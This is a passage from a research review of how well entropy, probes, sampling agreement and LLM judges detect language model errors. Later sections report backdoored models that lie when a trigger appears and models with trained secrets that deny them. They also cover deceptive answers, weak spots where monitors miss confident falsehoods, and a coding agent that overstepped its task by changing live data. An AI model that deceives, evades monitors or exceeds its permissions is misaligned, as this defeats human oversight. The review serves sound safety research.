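All three methods need the outcome of a decision soon after it is made. An arithmetic check or a hospital's dosage rules can supply the outcome automatically. For open-ended answers or subtle harm, someone usually has to read the output, which a scalar monitor was meant to avoid. The operator can label a random sample, but then evidence accumulates only as fast as the labels arrive, and slowly if failures are rare.

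Xie also suggests monitoring the scores themselves with a test such as CUSUM, which can work without labels. For example, a lasting shift in average entropy would show that something about the service has changed, but not whether errors have become more common. Xie proposes that after such an alarm the operator may need to suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate under the new conditions, which requires new labelled sequences.

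## How well do entropy and confidence pick out wrong answers?

A language model is trained to predict the next token of existing text, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. It minimises this penalty by matching how often each continuation occurs. If "The capital of France is" nearly always continues with "Paris", a well-trained model gives Paris almost all of the probability. The birth year of a minor painter may appear in the training text once or never, so the model minimises the penalty by spreading its probability over the plausible years. If there are 40 equally likely years, the entropy is 3.7 nats, and whichever year the model writes has a 39 in 40 chance of being wrong. Villani and colleagues also expect entropy to rise when a model makes things up, because the context and the training data no longer narrow the next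 token down to a few candidates.

This argument links entropy to how firmly the training text settled a question, not to whether the answer is true. A model can assign high confidence to a popular misconception that appeared often in its training text. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* with TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave models right and wrong answers instead of having the models write their own. On four models with up to 7 billion parameters, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 or 0.52, about the same as guessing, and semantic entropy had 0.55 to 0.60. P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct, scored 0.44 to 0.64. Linear probes on the same models scored 0.80 to 0.94.

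The gap nearly vanished on ordinary questions. On three question sets covering science, common sense and fact-checking, P(True) for the largest of the four models scored 0.93 to 0.95, while a simple classifier that used the model's activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. How well a score detects errors therefore depends heavily on which errors the test contains.

### Short factual answers

Villani and colleagues ran one of the broadest recent comparisons, testing ten models on eight question-answering datasets. The models included small open ones from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families, GPT-4o-mini, and three versions of GPT-4.1. Each model gave 500 answers per dataset, which GPT-4.1-nano graded.

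Their own method, the Calibrated Entropy Score, tries to use more of the entropy series than its average. The operator first pools the token entropies from many correct answers. For any value x, F(x) is the share of the pool at or below x. The score of a new answer is

CES = √( F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy) )

If an answer's mean token entropy is higher than that of 70 percent of the answers in the pool, and its highest token entropy is higher than that of 95 percent, its score is √(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.82. Including the highest entropy should help when the answer depends on one uncertain token, which an average would hide.

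The new score barely improved on perplexity. Its AUROC, averaged over the eight datasets, was 0.665 against perplexity's 0.660 for Llama 3 8B, and 0.678 against 0.674 for GPT-4o-mini. Villani and colleagues calculated these values on the same answers that had supplied the pool, so even this small gain might not hold on new data. Their comparison with averaged entropy adds little, because that measure's AUROC matches perplexity's to three decimals for both models on all eight datasets. Presumably they computed it as the average negative log-probability, which is the logarithm of perplexity and so ranks answers identically.

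With an AUROC of 0.67, a monitor with a 10 percent false alarm rate would catch only about a quarter of the errors, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The entropy of a single token distinguishes right from wrong answers even less well. In the median experiment, token entropies were 0.19 standard deviations higher in wrong answers than in right ones, which on the same assumption gives an AUROC of 0.55 for a single token.

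More computation did not reliably help. Semantic entropy averaged 0.64 for Llama 3 8B and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, below perplexity in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues had found that semantic entropy scored 0.10 higher than entropy over wordings. The results may differ because very short answers vary little in phrasing, so discounting phrasing changes little. Villani and colleagues also counted all wrong answers, including those a model gives consistently, which semantic entropy is not meant to detect.

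### Invented details in long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of names, dates and citations, some real and some invented. A single score for the whole answer cannot show which ones to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore scored each entity separately, by its most suspect token. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for every entity and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers compared output statistics with a linear probe and with a probe trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes.

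The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, with power at a 10 percent false alarm rate in brackets. LongFact questions require detailed factual answers, HealthBench covers medical questions and TriviaQA consists of short trivia questions. The monitors scored whole solutions to the mathematics problems in MATH.

| Score | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 (30%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.84 (55%) | 0.69 (32%) |
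| Perplexity | 0.71 (30%) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.81 (50%) | 0.78 (43%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 (39%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.79 (40%) |
| Linear probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.86 (69%) |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The contrast between short and long answers was even sharper for Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, entropy had an AUROC of 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. On LongFact, entropy fell to 0.74 and the probe only to 0.85. Entropy probably does worse on long answers because they involve many choices that don't depend on whether the model knows the facts. A trivia question has one answer, so when probability is spread over several, the model is usually unsure which is right. When a model lists landmark court cases, it could truthfully name any of several next, so entropy is high at the first token of a real case as well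 as an invented one.

The same mixture limits where a theorem from Villani and colleagues applies. They prove that their score's power approaches 100 percent as answers get longer, but they assume that every token of a wrong answer is drawn from a separate, more uncertain distribution. In a long answer with one invented citation, most tokens belong to true statements or the ordinary grammar around them.

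The probes had an advantage in this comparison because Obeso and colleagues trained them on about 25,000 labelled answers, while entropy and perplexity need no training. A human checker agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities. Labelling mistakes lower every method's score, but they may lower the probes' scores less, because the probes learned from labels with the same systematic mistakes as the test labels.

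A probe may also fail on questions unlike those in its training data. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on the three ordinary question sets, where the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets at once raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred better. They worked on mathematics even though their training data contained none. Probes trained on long answers did nearly as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers fell about 0.10 behind on long ones. Operators who can't label answers similar to their own service's traffic can't count on getting the figures in the table.

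At a 10 percent false alarm rate, even the best probes missed more than a quarter of the invented entities in long answers. When Obeso and colleagues used the probes to make a model decline doubtful questions, they could not meaningfully reduce invented answers without losing about half of the correct ones.

### Steps in a chain of reasoning

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compare output statistics and activations more fairly, because they trained a classifier on each using the same labels. They treated each sentence of a model's reasoning as a step, and Claude 4.5 labelled whether the step introduced a false or unsupported claim. It labelled 39 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's steps as introducing one.

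For each step, the classifier received a detailed summary of the token probabilities. Its 32 numbers included their mean, spread and extremes, the share below 0.3, the largest jump between neighbouring tokens and a ten-bin histogram. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.75, while classifiers that used activations from the same steps reached 0.84 to 0.88. Even the weakest of these, which used activations from only the least probable token in the step, beat the probability statistics by 0.09, so the activations evidently contain information about errors that is missing from the token probabilities.

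The labelling may have made the task somewhat easier than in real use. Claude had information on whether the final answer was right when it judged the steps, and Lu and colleagues discarded chains whose labels contradicted one another. Predicting a wrong final answer was harder than spotting a bad step. The best method predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on Llama, but 0.92 on a small DeepSeek reasoning model.

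Goel and colleagues separated these two tasks in an experiment with corrupted chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected a wrong earlier result with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models, while the best output statistic in each model scored between 0.57 and 0.69. This is probably because adding 5 to a wrong subtotal is no harder than adding it to the right one, so the next-token distribution need not widen. A model that was uncertain when it made an error can therefore still be confident in the later steps that build on it.

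Neither kind of score predicted which of the corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer. The probes scored 0.47 to 0.53, and the average negative log-probability scored about 0.41 on the two Llama models. But these figures rest on few cases. The models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the uncorrupted problems, apparently 86 per model, so the corruption could have spoiled at most 27 correct answers for each. The highest token entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on both tasks for both Llama models. A constant score would get this value, so the result may reflect how the experiment recorded entropy.

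### Length as a rival explanation

Like the total negative log-probability, the highest entropy in an answer tends to grow with length, because each additional token can raise the maximum but not lower it. Suppose one token in a hundred has very high entropy, whether or not the answer is right. The chance of at least one such token is 39 percent in a 50-token answer and 99 percent in a 500-token answer. If long answers are also wrong more often, the highest entropy will appear to detect errors even though it is only measuring length.

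Per-token averages have the opposite bias. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that perplexity and mean token entropy, which both already divide by length, still fall as Llama 3.1 8B's outputs get longer in translation, summarisation and mathematics. Part of the reason may be that later tokens have more context to constrain them.

A comparison of uncertainty scores should include the number of tokens as a baseline. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more elaborate detectors, because made-up answers tend to be longer and to vary more in length. Villani and colleagues included this baseline, and their score beat it in 85 percent of the experiments, by 0.085 in AUROC. Obeso and colleagues did not list length among their baselines. This omission matters most for their MATH results, where each solution gets the score of its most suspect token.

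Length can also distort the grading. Many studies grade an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris", only one word in six matches, and the combined score is 0.29. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the study records this correct answer as wrong. The total negative log-probability is also higher for that sentence than for "Paris" alone, which marks the sentence as more likely to be wrong. Because the grading and the log-probability err in the same direction, the AUROC rises.

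Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors unrelated to the uncertainty score pull the AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. If the errors and the score share a cause, such as length, the ranking of methods becomes biased. They then tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading, on four models and four datasets. Length detected wrong answers well when answers were graded by word overlap or a similar measure, but it came last when a language model graded them. The ranking of perplexity, total probability and probes also changed considerably. On 450 answers that people had marked, the language-model judges agreed best with the human marks.

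This result casts doubt on older comparisons that relied on word overlap, but it doesn't make length irrelevant. *The Illusion of Progress* found that made-up answers were longer even when a language model did the grading. The two studies differ on how much of length's success comes from the grading, so length is still worth including as a baseline. Grading with a language model can also introduce a bias shared by the grades and the uncertainty scores, particularly if the same model produces both.

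One way to control for length is to compare only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that uses hidden states and for a separate model that judges the output. Across four length bands, the detector's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 and the judge's between 0.89 and 0.97. The share of hallucinated cases varied between bands, but length alone would have scored only about 0.59, so it does not explain the detector's lead. An operator can also subtract the average score for answers of a given length, but this discards useful information when longer answers really are worse. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* found that quality depended on length in summarisation and mathematics, but not in translation.

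### Code

Token statistics are less informative for programs than for trivia answers, because one wrong token can break a program and two programs that look quite different can do exactly the same thing. However, tests can determine whether code works without a reference text.

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) measured how several scores correlate with passing the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. The correlation for mean token entropy was −0.42 for Llama, −0.23 for Qwen and −0.22 for DeepSeek. Higher entropy went with failure, as expected, but entropy accounts for only 5 to 17 percent of the variation in outcomes. Uncertainty from stated confidence correlated more weakly, at −0.33, −0.09 and −0.11 in the same order.

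One method had far higher correlations than the others, 0.84 and 0.78 on two of the models, but its score is computed from test results, which are also what it is meant to predict. Rakasi and colleagues generated several programs for each problem, ran the tests on all of them and took the share that passed. They call this share P(True), although it doesn't involve a model judging its own answer. Anyone able to compute it could test the program in question directly.

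The study also tested a system that acted on uncertainty. It used a probe that estimates semantic entropy from activations, rather than entropy or stated confidence. When the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system generated new programs, up to a limit of five attempts, until the estimate for one fell below the threshold. If none did, the system kept the least uncertain program. A second system generated programs until one passed the tests. The table shows the share of problems each model solved.

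| Model and problem set | First attempt | Retry when uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek, HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama, BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen, BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 38% |

Retrying on uncertainty lowered the success rate in five of the six cases. The losses on HumanEval are weak evidence, because Rakasi and colleagues used only 31 of its problems, so a fall from 81 to 77 percent amounts to one problem. The results on BigCodeBench, with 155 harder problems, support the same conclusion for two of the three models. The comparison with testing favors testing, since the system that used tests could retry until it passed the same ones that graded it. A programmer rarely has such complete tests in advance.

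The harm came partly from how the system retried. The first attempt took the most likely token at each step, while the retries sampled at random, so a false alarm replaced a working program with a random sample that might not work. The retries also made the system three to five times slower in most cases. The trigger might have been useful if the system had used it only to choose which programs to test.

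### Stated confidence and repeated samples

Stated confidence and agreement between samples need only the text of a model's replies, so they work where an interface hides the token probabilities. To measure agreement, or self-consistency, the operator asks the same question several times and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. The costs are very different:

| Signal | What the operator needs | Extra computation per answer |
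|---|---|---|
| Token statistics | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or one short reply |
| Agreement among ten samples | Text | Nine more answers |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | Text; token probabilities optional | Nine more answers and up to 45 comparisons |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Almost none after training |

For a model that reasons for 5,000 tokens before it answers, nine more samples mean 45,000 more tokens.

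Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement between sampled answers in three reasoning models on 17 tasks. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better unless the number of samples was large. Combining the two signals with only two samples raised the average AUROC by up to 0.12 and beat either signal alone, even when that signal had many more samples. Further samples added little. The combination probably helps because two samples can only agree or disagree, and a confidence rating helps to rank the many answers on which they agree. The gains were largest in mathematics, the main subject of these models' reasoning training, and smaller in the sciences and humanities.

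These results are much better than those Goel and colleagues, and Mason and Anand, obtained from small models without such training. Model size may explain some of the difference. However, *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) argues against dismissing small models, and notes that most tests of stated confidence have used large proprietary models and general knowledge tasks.

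An operator who can see token probabilities can make the ratings less coarse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over the ten digits a model could write as the first decimal of its confidence, weighting each by its probability. If the model gives 60 percent to a 9 and 40 percent to a 5, the usual method records 0.9, while the average is 0.79, counting each digit as the middle of its range. The averaged version had an AUROC of 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, and 0.88 after the model was trained for better calibration.

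*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that asking for confidence in the same prompt as the reasoning may change the reasoning and make mathematical answers less accurate. Asking for confidence in a separate question after the answer avoids this but requires another call to the model. Agreement between samples fails to reveal an error when reasoning leads the model to the same wrong answer on every attempt, the problem described in the title of *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026).

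### Frontier models and agents

Evidence on the strongest current systems is limited. The strongest models in the comparisons of token statistics above are Llama 3.3 70B among open models and GPT-4.1 among closed ones, and neither reasons at length before answering. Lu and colleagues' reasoning model has 8 billion parameters. Goel and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode switched on, and corrupted chains had lower peak entropy than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.31. That run is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because the replies to corrupted chains averaged only 90 tokens and reasoning cut the model's accuracy on clean problems from 29 to 13 percent.

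There is even less evidence for agents. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* studies the arguments that agents write for their actions, but its length comparison covers only about 310 cases, and its detector needs hidden states. An agent may also fail through a series of individually reasonable actions, or because it retrieved a false document, and neither should make the model's next-token predictions less certain.

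## Which failures leave no trace in the score?

No threshold on entropy can expose a failure that leaves a model as certain as before. The general limit comes from information theory, as the data-processing inequality. Let Y be whether an output is bad, X everything the system produced, including the text and the model's probabilities, S a score computed from X, and D a decision based on S alone. Then

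I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Each stage can lose information about Y but cannot add any. A better threshold or a sequential test may make fuller use of a score, but neither can recover a distinction that the score has lost.

Whatever rule an alarm applies to the score, the share of harmful outputs it catches can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the share of the harmful and harmless score distributions that doesn't overlap. If the distributions overlap by 80 percent, an alarm with a false alarm rate of 5 percent can catch at most 25 percent of the harmful outputs.

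Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Take one tablet every ... hours". It gives a probability of 0.9 to "six", which is safe for this drug, and 0.05 each to "four" and "eight". The entropy is 0.39 nats. Now suppose it instead gives 0.9 to "one", which is dangerous, and 0.05 each to "two" and "three". The probabilities are the same, so the entropy, the margin and the log-probability of the chosen token are the same too. If the probabilities also match at every other step, any rule based on these numbers gives the same result for both answers.

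The example shows only that such pairs can exist. How much the scores of good and bad outputs overlap in practice depends on the kind of failure and has to be measured.

### Confident loops

*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* traces one failure to the monitor's own formula. The paper concerns a small reasoning model with weights compressed to four bits each, so that it runs on cheap hardware. Models of this kind can get stuck repeating a passage. A tempting monitor adds up

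Dₜ = log p(wₜ) + Hₜ

over the answer, where p(wₜ) is the probability of the chosen token and Hₜ the entropy at that step. The two terms cancel on average when a model samples from its own distribution:

Σ p(w) log p(w) + Hₜ = −Hₜ + Hₜ = 0

The running total is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total is likely to drift, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds that limit. But the monitor can use the total to test only whether the system picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, which it does equally well in a correct proof and in nonsense.

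In a confident loop, even the random fluctuations in the total nearly vanish, because they are largest where the model is uncertain. If the next token has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has the rest, Dₜ is −0.001 + 0.008, or 0.007, so a hundred such tokens move the total by only 0.7. In the tablet example, a single unlikely token would move it by 2.6.

The paper tested the monitor on artificial token streams, 100 of each kind. The monitor raised an alarm on 63 percent of the healthy streams but only 42 percent of the confident loops. The false alarm rate is high partly because the monitor repeatedly checks against a limit meant for a single check.

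The replacement gets the missing information from the tokens themselves. It computes an alarm score

aₜ = min(1, 0.7 rₜ + 0.3 uₜ)

where rₜ measures how much of the recent text consists of recurring sequences and uₜ responds to jumps in entropy. Both run from 0 to 1. The monitor then accumulates evidence that aₜ is above its normal level, with a reset at zero as in CUSUM. On the artificial streams it caught every loop and raised no alarm on healthy text. This confirms the mechanism but says little about real use, since the paper constructed the streams to isolate exactly this difference.

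Results were more modest on the model's real answers to 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. With a normal level of 0.15, the monitor raised an alarm on 93 to 95 percent of answers, because even healthy ones averaged 0.23. The level was then raised to 0.41, the 90th percentile for healthy answers. For the compressed model, the alarm then caught 46 percent of failing answers, and 61 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with a base failure rate of 38 percent. The false alarm rate was about 20 percent, against a nominal 5 percent. An entropy jump alone adds at most 0.3, which is below the new level, so in practice this alarm depends on repetition.

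When the alarm fires, the system deletes the latest tokens and continues with different sampling settings. Accuracy rose from 63 to 69 percent for the compressed model and from 68 to 72 percent for the uncompressed one, and token use rose by 28 percent. With 100 problems, both gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.48).

Severe loops were rare, appearing in only one of the compressed model's 100 answers. Much more often, the model failed to stop before the limit of 2,048 tokens. It reached the limit in 49 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 6 percent of its right ones. Flagging every answer that reached the limit would have caught about the same share of errors as the calibrated monitor, with far fewer false alarms, but too late to redirect the reasoning.

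### Confident falsehoods

Anyone who looks at a loop will recognise it, but a false statement in fluent prose is harder to spot, so it matters more whether it shows up in the scores.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often small open models are wrong and certain about questions they can answer. They selected trivia questions that a model consistently got right when asked directly, then asked them in other natural ways that led to some wrong answers. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the margin and by semantic entropy, and for each measure set the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 9 and 43 percent of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the figure using first-token probability was 18 percent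 on TriviaQA and 40 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

These percentages cover only errors on questions the model could answer, not all errors. They may also be somewhat too high, because the study counted any answer that differed from the dataset's as wrong. A correct answer in unexpected words would look like a confident mistake.

Newer models also repeat their mistakes. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten answers per question. When a model hallucinated, all its answers fell into one group of similar meaning in 39 percent of cases on a set of ambiguous questions, rising to 99 percent on financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, so the researchers checked whether token probabilities could help. Depending on the dataset,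 between 21 and 56 percent of these cases had lower token uncertainty than the median case without a hallucination. A score with no predictive value would give 50 percent, so token probabilities helped on most datasets but not at all on the worst one.

The 99 percent figure probably overstates how consistent the models were. The study grouped answers by a numerical similarity score, which may treat two summaries as equivalent when they differ in one figure. A variant that kept the degrees of similarity instead of grouping the answers had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4 on the same summaries, compared with 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy. The answers evidently varied in a way related to errors, and the grouping step discarded that information.

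Mistakes that a model makes consistently are the hardest to detect. *REWIND (2026)* collected 20 answers to each mathematics question from the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Mean token entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, but wrong answers had lower entropy on questions the model usually failed than on those it usually solved. Entropy is therefore most useful for mistakes that the model might well correct on a second attempt. Popular misconceptions follow the same pattern. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, both close to zero. Invented citations can even have lower entropy than real ones.

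A model may also be uncertain when it first invents something and confident about everything that follows from it. For example, if it gives a scientist the wrong birthplace, it may be uncertain about the town but confident when it describes the scientist's school days there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in long answers from the Qwen3 family. Token entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim and lost half of the increase within one token. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for the first in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as common, 10,900 against 2,858, across four models with up to 8 billion parameters. A monitor that relies on semantic entropy is thus weaker on the larger group, although it may still help a reader find the first unsupported claim.

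Very short answers can hide uncertainty in a different way. *Do small language models know what they don't know? (2026)* found that small models often answer multiple-choice questions in a few tokens, each with a probability above 0.999, even when they are wrong. In one case, a model with half a billion parameters answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability above 99.9 percent, samples would almost never vary this much, so these presumably came from a different prompt or temperature. The case still shows that measured certainty can depend heavily on how the operator queries the model.

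Some tests of detectors count admissions of ignorance as hallucinations, which makes confident falsehoods look like less of a problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured? (2026)* separated these admissions from fabrications, which contain no verbal sign of doubt. Methods based on uncertainty gave their highest scores to the admissions and, in one setting, missed 50.4 percent of the fabrications. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models so rarely express doubt. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. This explains confident wording but doesn't by itself imply low token entropy, since a model can phrase a guess firmly while its probabilities remain spread over several answers.

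### Harm and deception

Harm lacks even the indirect link to entropy that factual errors have. A model that has learned a dangerous procedure well can write it out with little uncertainty. The same should be true of fluent deception, because once the context has settled which false claim to make, the words that express it may be as easy to predict as those of a true claim. We infer both arguments from how language models work, and measurements so far only partly support them.

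*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for a link between harm and entropy. The study made 1,000 jailbreak attempts on each of four small models. Harmful answers had a mean entropy of 1.02 to 1.41 nats, and safe refusals 0.48 to 0.91. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the reported effect sizes would correspond to AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. But refusals are formulaic and repeated many times in safety training, which may explain their low entropy. A helpful answer to a harmless question could have the same entropy as a harmful answer. The study did not test this, but it matters for monitoring ordinary traffic, where most outputs are neither harmful nor refusals.

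In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) measured deception more directly. They gave three open models scenarios with pressures or incentives to mislead, without asking for false answers. GPT-5-Nano classified each response as deceptive or not, based on the model's reasoning and answer. The researchers then compared the average probability of the tokens in the whole response with the model's stated belief, which is its rating of how likely its own answer was to be true. The table gives the AUROC for detecting deception from low values of each measure on two benchmarks.

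| Model and benchmark | Token probability | Stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, DeceptionBench | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Token probability had some value in most cases, and stated belief was better for two of the three models. The last row is based on only about 30 deceptive responses. The token average includes the model's reasoning, so some of the signal may come from deliberation about whether to mislead. The misleading answer alone might look more ordinary.

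When the researchers told the models to give false answers on a set of ethical dilemmas, entropy rose for GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash but fell by 0.06 to 0.14 nats for Qwen3-32B. A threshold set to catch lies by their high entropy would have flagged Qwen3-32B's honest answers more often than its false ones.

A further experiment used models with a backdoor: they had been trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a harmless trigger, such as a woman's name. Six combinations of model and trigger worked reliably enough to test. In five, token probability separated the false answers from correct ones with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.98, so these trained falsehoods usually left a trace. In the sixth, which used a version of Qwen2.5-72B, token probability had an AUROC of 0.45 and stated belief 0.53, both indistinguishable from guessing. The model gave its false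 answers an average belief of 0.87. It may have come to treat them as true, in which case it was not lying in the usual sense, but an operator watching these numbers would have missed the false answers either way.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on models with trained secrets. One model believed the user was a woman, wrote accordingly, and denied having any view of the user's gender when asked. The detectors included a classifier that asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and uses the log-probabilities of the replies. The study graded detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of power and the share of acceptable outputs left unflagged, on which guessing scores 0.5. When models lied because a prompt told them to, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85.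 On the models with trained secrets, the log-probability classifier and an established activation probe fell to about 0.5. A newer probe reached 0.65, and a judge that read the model's reasoning reached 0.82. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had kept only models whose hidden beliefs showed in their reasoning.

This last result concerns replies to follow-up questions, so it doesn't measure the entropy of the lie itself. None of these studies includes a highly capable model that has acquired a hidden goal by itself and lies to protect it, and Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have no examples of one. The claim that such deception would leave entropy unchanged is plausible but untested.

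### What a judge needs to see

The data-processing inequality applies to judges too, so a judge cannot recover information missing from its input. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, and such a cautious reply would often be right. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them. Whether the reply is correct depends on the passages, so nobody can grade it reliably from its wording alone.

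Kumar and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 when the judges saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document. Without the document, the most expensive judge did about as well as the cheapest, although it cost 10 to 17 times as much. A judge can sometimes make up for a missing source with general knowledge, which may be why the scores without the document were above 0.5. Kumar and colleagues point out that three similar results show a plateau but don't prove a limit on what a stronger judge could do.

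Giving the judge the source didn't always help much. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, where the judge perhaps could not make good use of so much text. For news summaries, a judge with the original article reached 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary lowered this to 0.618, because the judge began to reject true statements that the summary left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

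A judge that lacks part of the task does more harm when a system acts on its comments. In one experiment, models responded to instructions whose requirements a program could check, then revised their responses. The first responses met 84 percent of the requirements. After comments from a judge that was not given the instructions, the revised responses met only 70 percent. They met 87 percent when the models were simply told to revise, and 90 percent when the models were given an exact list of the failed requirements. An ordinary judge would usually be given the user's request, but hiding only the detailed requirements from the judge did nearly as much harm.

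To score an agent's output, a judge may need the agent's system prompt, permissions and tool results. Without them, the judge's score cannot reliably show that the agent broke a rule that appears only in that material.

### A verdict in one number

Even a judge with full access loses most of what it found when it reports a single number. A score from 1 to 10 can carry at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and carries less in practice because judges don't use all the values equally often. Kumar and colleagues calculate that a five-point scale could carry 2.3 bits, while the scores in one of their experiments carried 1.6. However, the accuracy of a report mattered more to its usefulness than the number of bits it could carry.

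Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how much a score depends on the model that assigns it. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had 16 models rate 2,904 records of coding agents from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophe). It had planted failures in real sessions, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. The reference scores came from a process in which several models reviewed each record with information about what had been planted.

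In one session, an agent that should only have fixed a bug and written tests ran a full production process and made hard-to-undo changes to live data. In another, an agent saved a website token and correctly explained that the token was public by design.

| Judge | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
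| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 gave both sessions a 2, and GPT-5.5 gave both a 7, so no threshold on either judge's score can separate the two cases. The judges' written explanations still contained the information missing from the scores. Sonnet 4.6 had correctly identified the unauthorised run, then discounted it because the fix worked and the system was internal. An operator can disagree with that reasoning only if they see the explanation as well as the score.

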